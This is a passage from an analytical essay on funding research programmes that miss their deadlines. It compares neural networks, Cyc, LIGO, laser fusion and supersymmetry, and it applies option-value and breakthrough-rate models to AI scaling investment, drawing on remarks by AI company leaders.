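The first line gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and 2θ is at least θ because θ isn't negative. That contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works. Minsky and Papert extended this kind of result to larger problems, such as deciding whether a figure is connected.

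The perceptron's supporters had a good answer to the proof, which covers networks with one layer of adjustable connections. A network with another layer in between can solve the problem easily. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a good way to train the extra layer, and they suspected that the extension would be "sterile". The supporters' answer implied a definite prediction, that networks would learn these tasks once somebody found a training method. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a training method that works out how much each inner connection contributed to an error. Their networks learned the two-input problem and larger versions of it.

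Meanwhile, money for neural networks "dwindled to almost nothing", according to a standard textbook quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts. Olazaran describes a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened two decades later. In a 1996 paper, he disputes the usual story that the proofs forced researchers to abandon the approach. He thinks researchers at the time could read the results in several ways, and that the harsher reading prevailed because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was gaining money and authority.

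If he is right, a loss of funding is weak evidence that an idea is bad. But he also holds, following sociologists such as Harry Collins, that one side's technical superiority results from the controversy's closing and so can't explain why it closed. That is hard to accept in a field where machines either solve a problem or fail to. The 1969 proofs are still correct, and back-propagation trained networks that earlier methods couldn't.

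Neural networks read handwritten cheques for American banks in the 1990s, but interest in them faded again until AlexNet's success in the 2012 image contest. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, attribute the takeover that followed to large datasets and faster computers rather than to any major intellectual advance. They say people noticed AlexNet's success quickly because the US government, after disappointing returns in the 1980s, had pushed AI towards benchmarks, which are shared tests with a single score. By 2012 a newcomer could therefore show publicly that it had beaten its rivals.

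Koch and Peterson's account agrees with Hinton's remark that the trouble had mainly been a question of scale. That may be true of the years after 1986, but in 1969 the problem was the design, because a single-layer perceptron with a billion weights would still fail the two-input problem. A funder who responded to Minsky and Papert by paying for bigger perceptrons would have gained nothing. The people who made good use of more time were looking for a different design. They needed little money, which is partly why the idea survived.

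### Cyc: learning will begin when enough has gone in

Symbolic AI, the approach that pushed neural networks aside, gave computers explicit facts and rules. By the early 1980s it was earning money through expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's knowledge of one narrow job. These programs were brittle, giving absurd answers to questions slightly outside that job. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had worked on programs that made discoveries, thought they lacked common sense. In 1984 he began the Cyc project to write all of that common sense down by hand.

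*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) illustrates the problem with two sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader understands that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news, though neither fact is stated. To understand this, a computer needs background facts, such as that people can't react to events they don't know about and that news of famous people travels. Cyc would hold such facts in a formal language.

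Facts were supposed to become easier to add as the system's knowledge grew, because people learn new things by relating them to what they already know. Eventually the system would be able to read and learn on its own. Under the strong scaling claim, too, an important new ability will appear if developers keep adding the input, though the amount needed is unspecified.

The 1985 plan was better than most that funders see today because it set goals, gave a measure for each, and described what the team would do after a failure. The team estimated that typing in a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, at about a paragraph a day, would take 150 person-years over roughly a decade. At the time, each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries, and the team guessed that this would fall to about 0.1 per article. They also wanted to encode one example of each of about 400 kinds of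 article. If that wasn't within reach after a few years, they wrote, "it will be time to rethink the entire project".

Cyc's developers said that if connecting it to other programs didn't improve them, it might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve", the point where growth turns steep, and they might have to wait until it neared its final size. This excuse passes the test of having been stated beforehand. It also had an implied time limit, because the encyclopedia had a known length and the project had a ten-year schedule.

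The Cyc team decided that encyclopedias mostly leave out common sense, so they stopped measuring progress by articles and began writing down what the articles assume. The change was sensible, since nobody prints the fact that you have to be awake to eat, but it removed the project's only defined endpoint, and the deadline with it. Lenat kept moving the date in later forecasts, both in his own articles and in press interviews.

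| Forecast made in | What was to happen | What did happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Most of the common sense behind an encyclopedia encoded in about ten years | A million hand-written rules by 1995, after 100 person-years |
| 1991 | At about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995, Cyc learns faster by reading than from its staff | About a tenth of that number by 1995, and staff still entering rules |
| 1995 | High hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | About 1.5 million entries by 2001 |
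| 2001 | 100 million entries by 2007, with help from the public, and all human knowledge by about 2011 | About 30 million entries by the early 2020s |

In *CYC*, a progress report, Lenat (1995) recalled that he had begun the project "knowing we had little chance of success", and that the original plan was to enter a million rules by hand so that learning could start in the mid-1990s. By 1995 the million rules had been entered, but the team was still moving towards the transition to learning. Lenat also argued that the number of rules was misleading, because one rule saying that different professions rarely overlap, plus a thousand simple ones, can replace a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons".

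He was right about that, but the argument still did damage, because the number of entries had been the project's main public measure and nothing replaced it. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and couldn't do. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Cyc was about to reach the knee or never would.

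In *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Lenat said that part of the reason for selling Cyc more widely was its "doneness". The system did have uses. It flagged a possible case of insider dealing by combining an organisation chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with the rule that people who sit together know each other. But staff still interviewed experts and entered their answers for every new customer. The contents page of an overview by Cycorp (2021), the company that owns the system, lists understanding natural language as "The Next Frontier", a stage Lenat had expected to reach in the mid-1990s.

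Liu's *Cyc* reports that the Cyc project took 40 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, about 13 times the labour that the 1985 plan set aside for the encyclopedia. Liu found no evidence of general intelligence in the system. In Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the AI researcher Ken Forbus defends Cyc as the first proof that explicit rules could capture a large part of common sense, and says his own group used its representations for decades. Those are real benefits, but not the ones Lenat had asked people to wait for.

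One of Lenat's claims turned out to be checkable. In 1995 he wrote that statistics do not resolve who "they" are in pairs of sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". Answering takes knowledge about police and demonstrators. By 2019 a language model trained on text, the kind of system that overtook Cyc, was getting about 90% right on a standard set of these puzzles.

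### Gravitational waves: a silence everyone could have predicted

Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that violent events, such as two stars spiralling into each other, send out ripples that stretch and squeeze space. The American LIGO detectors look for these ripples by bouncing laser light along two arms, each 4 kilometres long, and comparing the lengths. The expected waves change a length by about one part in 10²¹, so each arm would change by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, or a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

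Physicists had strong reasons to believe in gravitational waves before anyone detected one. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered two dead stars orbiting each other, and over the following years the orbit shrank at the rate Einstein's theory predicts if waves are carrying energy away. It was uncertain whether anyone could build a quiet enough detector and how often suitable events happen nearby. Joseph Weber had claimed detections in 1969, but other groups that built similar instruments saw nothing.

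The LIGO team's 1989 proposal to the National Science Foundation had two stages. The first detectors would prove the technology and might, with luck, detect gravitational waves. An upgrade about ten times as sensitive would probably detect them. A detector that is ten times as sensitive can detect sources about ten times as far away, so it covers about a thousand times as much space.

Some promises went further than the proposal. Kip Thorne, one of the founders, bet the astrophysicist Jeremiah Ostriker in 1981 that somebody would detect the waves before 2000, and he lost. The team planned to start searching in 1998 but did not start until 2002. The first detectors ran on and off until 2010 without finding any waves.

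The collaboration's excuse for finding nothing was that its instruments weren't sensitive enough yet, and in 2010 it published estimates of how many detections to expect. Its realistic estimate for merging pairs of neutron stars, a kind of very dense dead star, was 0.02 detections a year with the first instruments and 40 a year with the upgrade. If the programme was sound, the first instruments had a 98% chance (e^(−0.02)) of detecting none in a year, so finding none barely changed the odds that it was sound. The upgrade would be a much harder test, because at 40 a year, a year without a detection would be practically impossible. Even at the pessimistic estimate of 0.4 a year, there would be only a 14% chance of five years without one.

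On 14 September 2015, as LIGO's two upgraded detectors were starting up 3,000 kilometres from each other, they recorded the same signal seven milliseconds apart. It came from two merging black holes and stretched space by about one part in 10²¹. Most forecasters had expected the first signal to come from neutron stars. By then the National Science Foundation had spent about $1.1 billion on the project over some four decades.

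### Laser fusion: the threshold that kept growing

The National Ignition Facility in California also had a calculated threshold, and the calculation was wrong for forty years. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small gold can, and X-rays from the can's walls crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse. If the fusion heats the surrounding fuel enough, the burn sustains itself. Physicists call this ignition. In practice, the facility counted a shot as ignition if it released more fusion energy than the laser delivered.

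In 1972 John Nuckolls and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a laser of about one kilojoule might break even. Later lasers exceeded that energy without reaching ignition. Livermore finished Nova in 1984, and it also failed to reach ignition, as its designers had hoped it would. The National Ignition Facility, completed in 2009, delivered nearly 2,000 kilojoules. It was years late and cost about $3.5 billion, several times its first budget. A sceptic could fairly have said that physicists had asked for a bigger machine several times and had been wrong each time.

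The campaign to reach ignition was due to finish by the end of September 2012. Simulations had indicated that the facility's energy would be enough. The best shots by then released two or three kilojoules, about a thousandth of the energy the laser put in.

The scientists blamed flaws in the implosion, especially ripples on the capsule's surface that grew until cold material mixed into the fuel. They therefore expected a stronger opening laser pulse to raise the yield, because the capsule would compress less but stay smoother. By 2014 the yield had risen about tenfold, to around 26 kilojoules.

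Then progress slowed. A government review published in 2016 judged ignition unlikely within two years and uncertain within five. That was reasonable on the evidence, because 26 kilojoules is a little over 1% of the target. On a logarithmic scale, though, the scientists had covered more than a third of the distance from the 2012 result to the target. Todd made the same point about small benchmark scores. Self-heating also makes the yield climb steeply near the threshold, so the last part went quickly. The yield reached 170 kilojoules in February 2021 and 1,350 in August. On 5 December 2022 a shot released 3,150 kilojoules from 2,050 kilojoules of laser light.

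Ignition arrived ten years late and fifty years after Nuckolls's paper. Congress might well have stopped paying in 2012 if ignition had been the only product. It kept spending several hundred million dollars a year because the facility also supplies data for maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions. The 2022 result met the scientific definition of success but was still far from a power station, since the laser drew about 300,000 kilojoules from the grid for that shot. As in the fibre-optic boom, working technology did not guarantee a commercial return.

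### Supersymmetry: particles always slightly out of reach

Supersymmetry is a theory in which every known particle has a partner with a different spin, a quantum property. Physicists developed it in the 1970s, and by the early 1980s many liked it because it might solve a puzzle about the Higgs particle. Calculations suggested that quantum effects should make the Higgs enormously heavy. The partners' effects would cancel most of this extra mass if the partners weren't too heavy.

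In 1988, Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice proposed a way to judge when the partners were too heavy. They asked by what percentage a known quantity, the squared mass of a particle called the Z, would change if one of the theory's inputs changed by 1%. They considered 10% acceptable, but a much larger change would mean that the inputs had to be suspiciously well matched. The percentage grows roughly with the square of the partners' masses, so if partners at 500 GeV give 10%, partners at 2,000 GeV give 160%.

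This showed experimenters where to look, and many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to find the partners soon after collisions began in earnest in 2010, but it didn't. Within about a decade, its two main experiments had ruled out a gluon partner lighter than roughly 2,200 GeV in the simplest versions of the theory. In 2000, a group of physicists in Copenhagen had bet on whether anyone would find a partner particle by 2010. They extended the deadline to 2016 because the collider was late, and the losers settled the bet with cognac that August.

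Supporters answered that the partners were heavier than they had thought, or decayed in ways that were hard to see. Each answer predicted a range of masses for the next search to test, but none of these predictions came true, so the changes were ad hoc₂ in Lakatos's terms. The theory sets no upper limit on the partners' masses. It only favours low ones, and supporters can relax that preference. In 2004 some theorists gave up the cancellation argument and kept the rest of the theory, which removed the main reason for expecting the partners at the collider.

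The simplest version of supersymmetry made one correct prediction, that the Higgs particle would be lighter than about 135 GeV. In 2012 physicists at the collider found it at 125 GeV. This is only weak evidence for supersymmetry, because the standard theory, which has no partner particles, also allows that mass. The collider cost about $5 billion to build, but its first purpose was to find the Higgs, so it would be unfair to count the whole sum as spending on supersymmetry.

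### The five compared

| Programme | Promise | What its supporters said after the miss | Something to check? | Time and money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | A machine that reads and writes, about 1959 | One layer is too few | Yes: extra layers would learn the failed tasks | 54 years to AlexNet; small sums for most of it | Succeeded, with a new training method and far more compute |
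| Cyc | Learning by reading, mid-1990s | Not enough knowledge entered yet | Barely: the required amount kept changing | 40 years, $200 million | Sold as software, but the promised learning never came |
| LIGO | Probable detection with the second detectors | The first were too insensitive | Yes: a detection rate for the upgrade | Four decades, $1.1 billion | Detected waves in 2015 |
| Laser fusion | Ignition by September 2012 | The capsule mixes and breaks up | Yes: smoother implosions would yield more | 50 years, $3.5 billion for the last machine alone | Ignition in December 2022 |
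| Supersymmetry | Partner particles early in the collider's life | The partners are heavier or hidden | Yes, but with no upper limit | Over 40 years; shares a $5 billion collider | Nothing found, nothing refuted |

### What a funder could have seen at the time

LIGO had a strong case because its threshold came from outside the programme. Astronomers had already tested the theory that predicted the size of the waves on Hulse and Taylor's stars, and engineers could measure the noise in the detectors. Laser fusion's threshold came from simulations of the process in doubt, and that threshold rose about two-thousandfold. A calculated threshold is therefore only as reliable as the evidence behind the calculation. Cyc's threshold was an informed guess, and supersymmetry's was a judgement about how much coincidence physicists should tolerate.

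In each success, results also improved before the payoff, though not always continuously. LIGO's noise fell from one run to the next, fusion yields rose more than tenfold within two years of the missed deadline, and neural networks were reading cheques two decades before they became widely known. Cyc grew from one million entries to thirty million, but entries measured the staff's input, and the project published no measure of its results. A laboratory that tells its funders how many chips it has bought is also reporting input. Test loss and scores on unpublished tasks are closer to fusion yields because they measure results.

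Independent checks keep a programme from seeming successful, or close to success, when it isn't, but they don't make success more likely. Two separate experiments searched for supersymmetric particles and found none, though their results were excellent. In the 1970s, Weber's critics provided this kind of check on his gravitational wave claims, but nobody was in a position to do the same for Cyc.

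Relying on these features would also have led a funder to make one serious mistake. In 1975 neural networks had no calculated threshold, no improving score and hardly anyone left to check them. A committee applying the lessons of the other four programmes would have cut off their funding, as most committees did. The idea survived because a few people could pursue it cheaply. A rule for refusing requests for billions therefore need not apply to the small grants that support a professor and two students.

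Another reason not to rely on the pattern is that it could have arisen by chance. If a feature didn't matter and whether each programme had it were a coin toss, there would still be a 2/32, or 1 in 16, chance that it separated the three successes perfectly from the other two, in either direction. Anyone who tries twenty such features has about a 70% chance of finding at least one that fits. There are also reasons to think the features here matter, and those reasons deserve more weight than the fit.

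### Why the sample misleads

Histories can overstate how often programmes that asked for more time succeeded, because successes make good stories and failures usually don't unless they are spectacular. Chemists still tell Prout's story, for example, because isotopes partly vindicated him. Suppose a hundred programmes ask for more time and ten eventually succeed. If historians write about nine of the successes but only five of the ninety failures, someone who reads all the histories will see a success rate of 64% (nine out of fourteen) when the true rate is 10%.

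LIGO and the fusion laser are among the five programmes here because they worked, and Cyc because it failed on a large scale. So three successes in five can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how often such programmes recover.

The histories are also unreliable, and in AI they tend to exaggerate the early promises. A much-quoted 1970 article in Life magazine reported that Minsky had predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser reports that Minsky denied saying this, and that the article had many other errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Some researchers did make bold forecasts, but these weren't typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Accounts also disagree about when the field was in trouble. One textbook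 describes a "dose of reality" from 1966 to 1973, while the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson dates the boom from about 1975.

Muehlhauser did find slippage in forecasts. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass people by 1978. By 1970 his guess was about 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

Calculating a base rate requires a record of every programme from its start. Drug development comes closest to having one, because companies have to register trials. In 2014 Michael Hay and colleagues followed thousands of drug programmes and found that about one in ten that entered human trials ended in approval. That rate applies only to drugs at that stage of testing, and nobody has a comparable register of large scientific or technological programmes.

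Drug trials have also produced some of the best evidence on stopping projects too late. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Young companies that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second. Their drugs did worse in the second phase and were less likely to win approval. The pattern was stronger in young companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one real prospect are reluctant to give it up, whereas a company with several can drop the weak ones. An AI laboratory whose whole value rests on scaling is in the same position as the young drug companies, although the pattern may not carry over to AI.

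Stopping too early is much harder to study, because an abandoned programme produces no results to compare. The nearest evidence comes from citations. In 2015, Qing Ke and colleagues searched 22 million scientific papers for "sleeping beauties", which other researchers ignore for years and then suddenly start citing. They found no sharp line between these and ordinary papers, and concluded that long-delayed recognition is less exceptional than earlier work had suggested. The study shows that science overlooks good ideas for decades at a time, but not how many it loses for good, because citation counts can't distinguish a good paper that is never rediscovered from one that deserved to be ignored.

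A research council could list the programmes it had decided to cut, choose a few by lottery, and fund them for another five years. If several paid off, the council would know that it had been stopping too soon.

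## When is an unlikely payoff worth more money?

A funder whose confidence in scaling has fallen to 20% can still be right to keep paying for it. Suppose another $1 billion would buy a one-in-five chance of something worth $10 billion to her. She will probably lose the money, but the chance is worth $2 billion, twice its price. If the same $1 billion bought a 90% chance of a result worth only $1 billion, she should refuse, because that chance is worth $900 million. So the probability of success isn't enough to decide whether to pay. She also needs to know what success would be worth, what another year costs, and whether she can change her mind later.

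### The right to stop

Suppose an oil company thinks a field has a 30% chance of earning $400 million and a 70% chance of losing $200 million. On average, drilling loses $20 million, so the company shouldn't drill. But if a $10 million seismic survey would reveal which kind of field it is, the company can drill only if the field is profitable. It then earns 0.3 × $400 million − $10 million, or $110 million on average. The survey is worth buying because the company can act on what it learns. Economists call the value of having such a choice "option value".

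Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out what this means for research that runs in stages. The funder pays for each stage as it comes, learns more about the final benefit, and can quit at any point, but she receives nothing unless she finishes. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, m her present estimate of the benefit, and σ the standard deviation of that estimate, a measure of how far off it may be. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve and shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, she should continue as long as

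> C < the average of Y over all values of Y above m

where Y is a random quantity with a bell-curve distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. This table gives the lowest estimate that justifies continuing when finishing would cost $100 million.

| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest estimate that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| None | $100 million |
| $50 million | $79 million |
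| $100 million | $30 million |
| $125 million | about zero |
| $200 million | −$104 million |

The benefit is net of the cost of using the result, so it can be negative. For example, a new industrial process might be more expensive to run than the old one. The funder would abandon such a project before finishing it, so she avoids the negative benefit but keeps the chance of a large positive one. Once the uncertainty exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost, she should continue even if she expects the benefit to be negative.

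This supports paying for research that looks unpromising, but only in stages. Roberts and Weitzman add that if the funder can choose the order, she should begin with the stages that teach her most per dollar. Suppose a laboratory plans four models, each costing ten times as much as the last, from $10 million to $10 billion. The first three take about a tenth of the total, so if the hoped-for abilities haven't appeared by then, the funder can stop and save the other nine tenths.

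The company must also be able to use its right to stop. Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion of its computing contracts, while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company with such contracts has given up its option to quit, perhaps in exchange for a lower price or earlier access to computing. An investor who hears that a laboratory is "learning as it goes" should check which payments the laboratory could still avoid after learning something bad.

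Roberts and Weitzman assume that each small piece of news changes the funder's estimate only a little. They leave out projects with sudden breakthroughs, for which they suggest the name "Eureka." Many defenders of scaling are promising exactly this kind of project.

### How long to wait for a breakthrough

A simpler condition covers the Eureka case. Let c be the yearly cost, b the breakthrough rate if the programme is sound, V the value of the breakthrough to the funder, and p her present confidence that the programme is sound. Over the next year, she pays c for a chance of roughly p × b at a prize of V. She should continue while

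> p × b × V > c

As years pass without a breakthrough, p falls, as described in the earlier section on lowering confidence, until the left side no longer exceeds the right. Three cases, each starting from p = 0.5, give very different answers.

- **b = 0.5 and V = 10c.** The average wait is two years and the prize is worth ten years' costs. She should continue while p is above 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2. Her confidence reaches that level after about 2.8 years of silence, and she should stop.
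- **b = 0.05 and V = 10c.** The average wait is twenty years. She would need p to exceed 1/(0.05 × 10) = 2, which is impossible, so she should never start. Even a programme that was certainly sound would cost her twenty years' spending, on average, for a prize worth ten.
- **b = 0.05 and V = 100c.** The required confidence is 0.2 again, but confidence falls ten times more slowly, so she should wait about 28 years.

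In the case that ends after 2.8 years, she has only a 37.5% chance of getting the breakthrough before she stops, yet her average profit is about 1.6 years' costs. She profits only because she can stop. If she had promised to pay for ten years unless a breakthrough came sooner, she would lose about one year's costs on average.

One in four sound programmes would produce nothing in those 2.8 years, so she will sometimes abandon one that would have worked. A funder who never abandons a sound programme is almost certainly paying for too many bad ones.

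In the fuller model of Cripps and colleagues, a sound project keeps producing breakthroughs, so the first is worth more than its own prize. With a prize worth ten years' safe income, an average wait of two years and a 5% interest rate, a lone funder should continue until her confidence falls to about 2%, which takes 7.6 years instead of 2.8. At a 20% interest rate, she should stop after 5.3 years. She should use the longer deadline only if she expects one success to bring a stream of others that she could profit from.

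### Patience and the size of the prize

If the funder starts at 0.5, she should wait ln(bV/c − 1)/b years, where ln is the natural logarithm. This table applies the formula to larger prizes and longer waits.

| Average wait if the programme is sound | V = 10c | V = 100c | V = 1,000c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (b = 0.5) | 2.8 years | 7.8 years | 12 years |
| 20 years (b = 0.05) | never start | 28 years | 78 years |
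| 200 years (b = 0.005) | never start | never start | 277 years |

If a defender of scaling changes the prediction from "soon" to "eventually", the argument for more funding fails unless the predicted payoff also grows. But if the predicted payoff can grow without limit, it can justify more funding after any number of failures the funder might see in her lifetime. "Keep scaling, it will pay off" then can't be tested, even if its defender accepts all the arithmetic.

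A laboratory may raise money by promising a product worth ten years' costs, then say after 2.8 years without a breakthrough that the real prize is a transformed economy, worth a hundred years' costs. The higher estimate gets it five more years of funding, though the only new fact is the lack of a breakthrough. The funder should therefore write down V, the value of the payoff, at the start, and require as much evidence to raise it as she would for any other revised forecast. V should count only what she will receive, which for a shareholder may be a small part of what a transformed economy is worth.

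A rising budget has the opposite effect. The formula assumes a constant cost, but leading AI models have cost more every year. If b is 0.5 and the prize is worth a hundred times the first year's cost, she should wait 7.8 years if the cost stays constant but only about 2.3 years if it triples every year. A laboratory can answer that larger budgets bring the breakthrough sooner, but it should then say how much sooner.

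### "The risk of underinvesting"

Company heads usually compare the regret of building too little with the regret of building too much, and rarely mention breakthrough rates. In July 2024, an analyst asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the industry might soon have too many data centres and whether AI models were nearing a limit. He answered that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us here" (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). He said that if Google built too much, it could put the equipment to other uses over a long life.

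His argument depends more on the loss being small than on the prize being huge, so it is easier to check. It is convincing for buildings and power connections, less so for short-lived servers, and weakest for a company without a search engine or video site that could use the spare machines. He limits it to Google with the words "for us here", though other companies' investors may hear it as a general rule.

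Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, defended the spending again in October 2026. *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* (Lake, 2026) reports that an interviewer asked her about the view of Chris Wood, a strategist at the bank Jefferies, that cheap Chinese models would take customers and the boom would end in "massive capital destruction". Porat called it illogical to think that a company short of capacity couldn't earn a return on more. But a shortage shows only that customers want more computing at today's price, and Wood expects that price to fall, as the price of fibre capacity did.

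Mark Zuckerberg's version of the argument depends much more on the size of the payoff. In September 2025, shortly after Meta had committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and operations through 2028, he said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, according to Fortune (2025), but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is possible in three years and a company has built for it to arrive in five, he said, that company will be out of position for what he considers the most important technology in history.

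Zuckerberg's comparison depends on two numbers he didn't give, the chance q that superintelligence comes early and the amount L that Meta would lose by being late. Building fast is the better choice if q × L is more than (1 − q) × $200 billion. If L is $2 trillion, q has to exceed about 9%. If L is $20 trillion, 1% is enough. A speaker who can make L as large as he likes can therefore justify any budget. L should include only the loss that faster building would prevent, which is zero if a rival would have got there first anyway or if Meta could rent computing when it needed it.

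### Buying too early

The comparison also assumes that a company survives its mistake. In February 2026, Dario Amodei explained to Patel why Anthropic couldn't count on that. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but data centres take a year or two to arrange, so he would have to order the computing for that much revenue well in advance. He said that if he ordered $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion.

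In the same interview, Amodei put the chance of AI matching a "country of geniuses" within one to three years at about 50%, and within ten years at 95% or more. He was unsure how soon customers would pay for it, and thought that trillions in revenue might follow a year or several years later. Patel pressed him on why someone with those beliefs would not buy far more computing power. Amodei's answer was that a company can be right about what AI will do and still go bankrupt if it is wrong by one year about when the revenue arrives.

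Amodei accepted the risk of buying too little, which so far looks like the more likely mistake. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $67 billion a year, ahead of even the tenfold path. The company has since taken on far larger commitments. Mowshowitz reports that it had about $131 billion on hand in late October. That money and the proceeds of its November share sale would together cover only about half of the contracts it can't cancel, so Amodei's warning applies to his own company more now than when he gave it.

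A company that fears being late can buy in stages. If it secures land, permits and power connections first and orders chips as demand appears, it can shorten its delay without risking its survival on a prediction of when demand will arrive. It will still have to wait for chips if many other companies want them at the same time.

### Rivals

Amodei said in December 2025 that competition created "a lot of pressure to push things", according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. This pressure can make each company's spending reasonable but the total excessive. In a simple example, two laboratories compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can spend $20 billion or $40 billion. If they spend the same amount, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one outspends the other, its chance is 80%. The table gives one laboratory's average profit.

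| | Rival spends $20 billion | Rival spends $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| It spends $20 billion | $30 billion | nothing |
| It spends $40 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |

Each laboratory does better by spending more, whatever its rival does. Both therefore spend $40 billion and expect $10 billion each, when both could have expected $30 billion. The extra $40 billion they spend between them creates nothing and only decides who wins. An investor who owns shares in both laboratories, as most pension funds do, would have preferred that both spend less. Heavy spending by every large company is therefore poor evidence that the spending is worthwhile overall.

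The model of Cripps and colleagues gives the opposite result, too little spending. In it, every laboratory sees every result and loses nothing when another makes a breakthrough, so each prefers to let the others pay for the experiments. With the numbers used earlier, three cooperating laboratories would put in about 9.6 years of work between them before giving up. Acting separately, they would stop after a combined total of about 7.6, the same as one laboratory alone. AI companies copy one another's published methods but also compete for the same customers, and their present budgets suggest that competition is the stronger influence.

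Sam Altman said in September 2026 that he was comfortable with OpenAI's plans but "worried about the world's compute buildout plans", Kiplinger reports. Andy Jassy denied that there was a bubble, "at least for Amazon". Each may be right about his own company, but if most companies expect to be among the winners, some are wrong.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

Philosophers have a more general worry about letting the size of a payoff outweigh its improbability. In a 2009 paper, "Pascal's Mugging", Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But he decides by multiplying the chance of a reward by its value, and the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubt, so he hands over the wallet.

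Ignoring small chances also causes a problem, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas analysed in a paper on tiny probabilities and enormous values. Suppose you have a guaranteed prize and can swap it for a 99% chance of one ten times as good, then keep swapping on the same terms. Each swap looks sensible, but after a thousand you have only about one chance in 23,000 of an unimaginably large prize. To avoid this, you must either refuse some swap, however large the prize it offers, or deny that a series of improvements must leave you better off. Both options are hard to accept, and philosophers haven't agreed on a solution.

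The Pascal's mugging objection applies when a defender of scaling concedes that the chance of success is very small but argues that the size of the prize makes up for it. Most AI investments aren't like this. Someone who gives scaling a 20% chance of paying off, for example, isn't relying on a tiny probability. Funders' estimates are also least reliable when the chance is very small, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance by judgement, and the difference changes the expected payoff a thousandfold.

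Choosing among proposals makes the problem worse. Suppose ten proposals are equally good, but estimates of their value are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The proposal that looks best will be overvalued by a factor of about 35, because the funder picks the one with the largest overestimate. These errors tend to be larger when the claimed payoff is larger.

A rule that gamblers use gives her a sensible limit. In 1956, the physicist John Kelly worked out what share of your money to stake on a repeated bet if you want it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. If you win with probability w, and a win earns B dollars per dollar staked, the share is w − (1 − w)/B. For a 20% chance of winning nine dollars per dollar staked, the share is about 11%. It never exceeds w, however large B becomes, so under this rule she would stake at most a thousandth of her money on a one-in-a-thousand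 chance. Kelly's rule suits an investor who has to live with her losses. A foundation that wants to do the most good on average might reasonably stake more, but it would still need a limit.

### What else could the money do?

So far, the alternative to paying has been to keep the money, but the funder could also spend it on something else, including other routes to the same prize. Amodei gave Patel the example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, half of it on training, and could raise the training share to 70%. Spending that extra $20 billion on training would give the company 1.4 times as much training compute. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the gain from ten times the compute, that would raise a model's score on an academic test from 50% to about 53%. Amodei thinks the money might do more if the company spent it on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

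In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that even if every scientist agrees which approach is most likely to work, the field may do better if some of them work on another, because the hundredth person on the favourite adds less than the first person on a rival. Logarithmic returns to scale strengthen his argument. Suppose a $10 billion scaling programme has a 60% chance of success, and cutting it to $9 billion lowers that chance by half a percentage point. The other $1 billion could fund ten different approaches at $100 million each. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one approach works, including scaling, would rise to about 63%.

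The weakest assumption here is that the ten approaches succeed or fail independently. If they all depended on the same missing idea, the overall chance of success would be 59.9%, slightly less than if she had put everything into scaling. A funder who wants to spread the risk should therefore look for approaches that would fail for different reasons. Funding ten start-ups that all need the same chips and customers spreads the risk very little.

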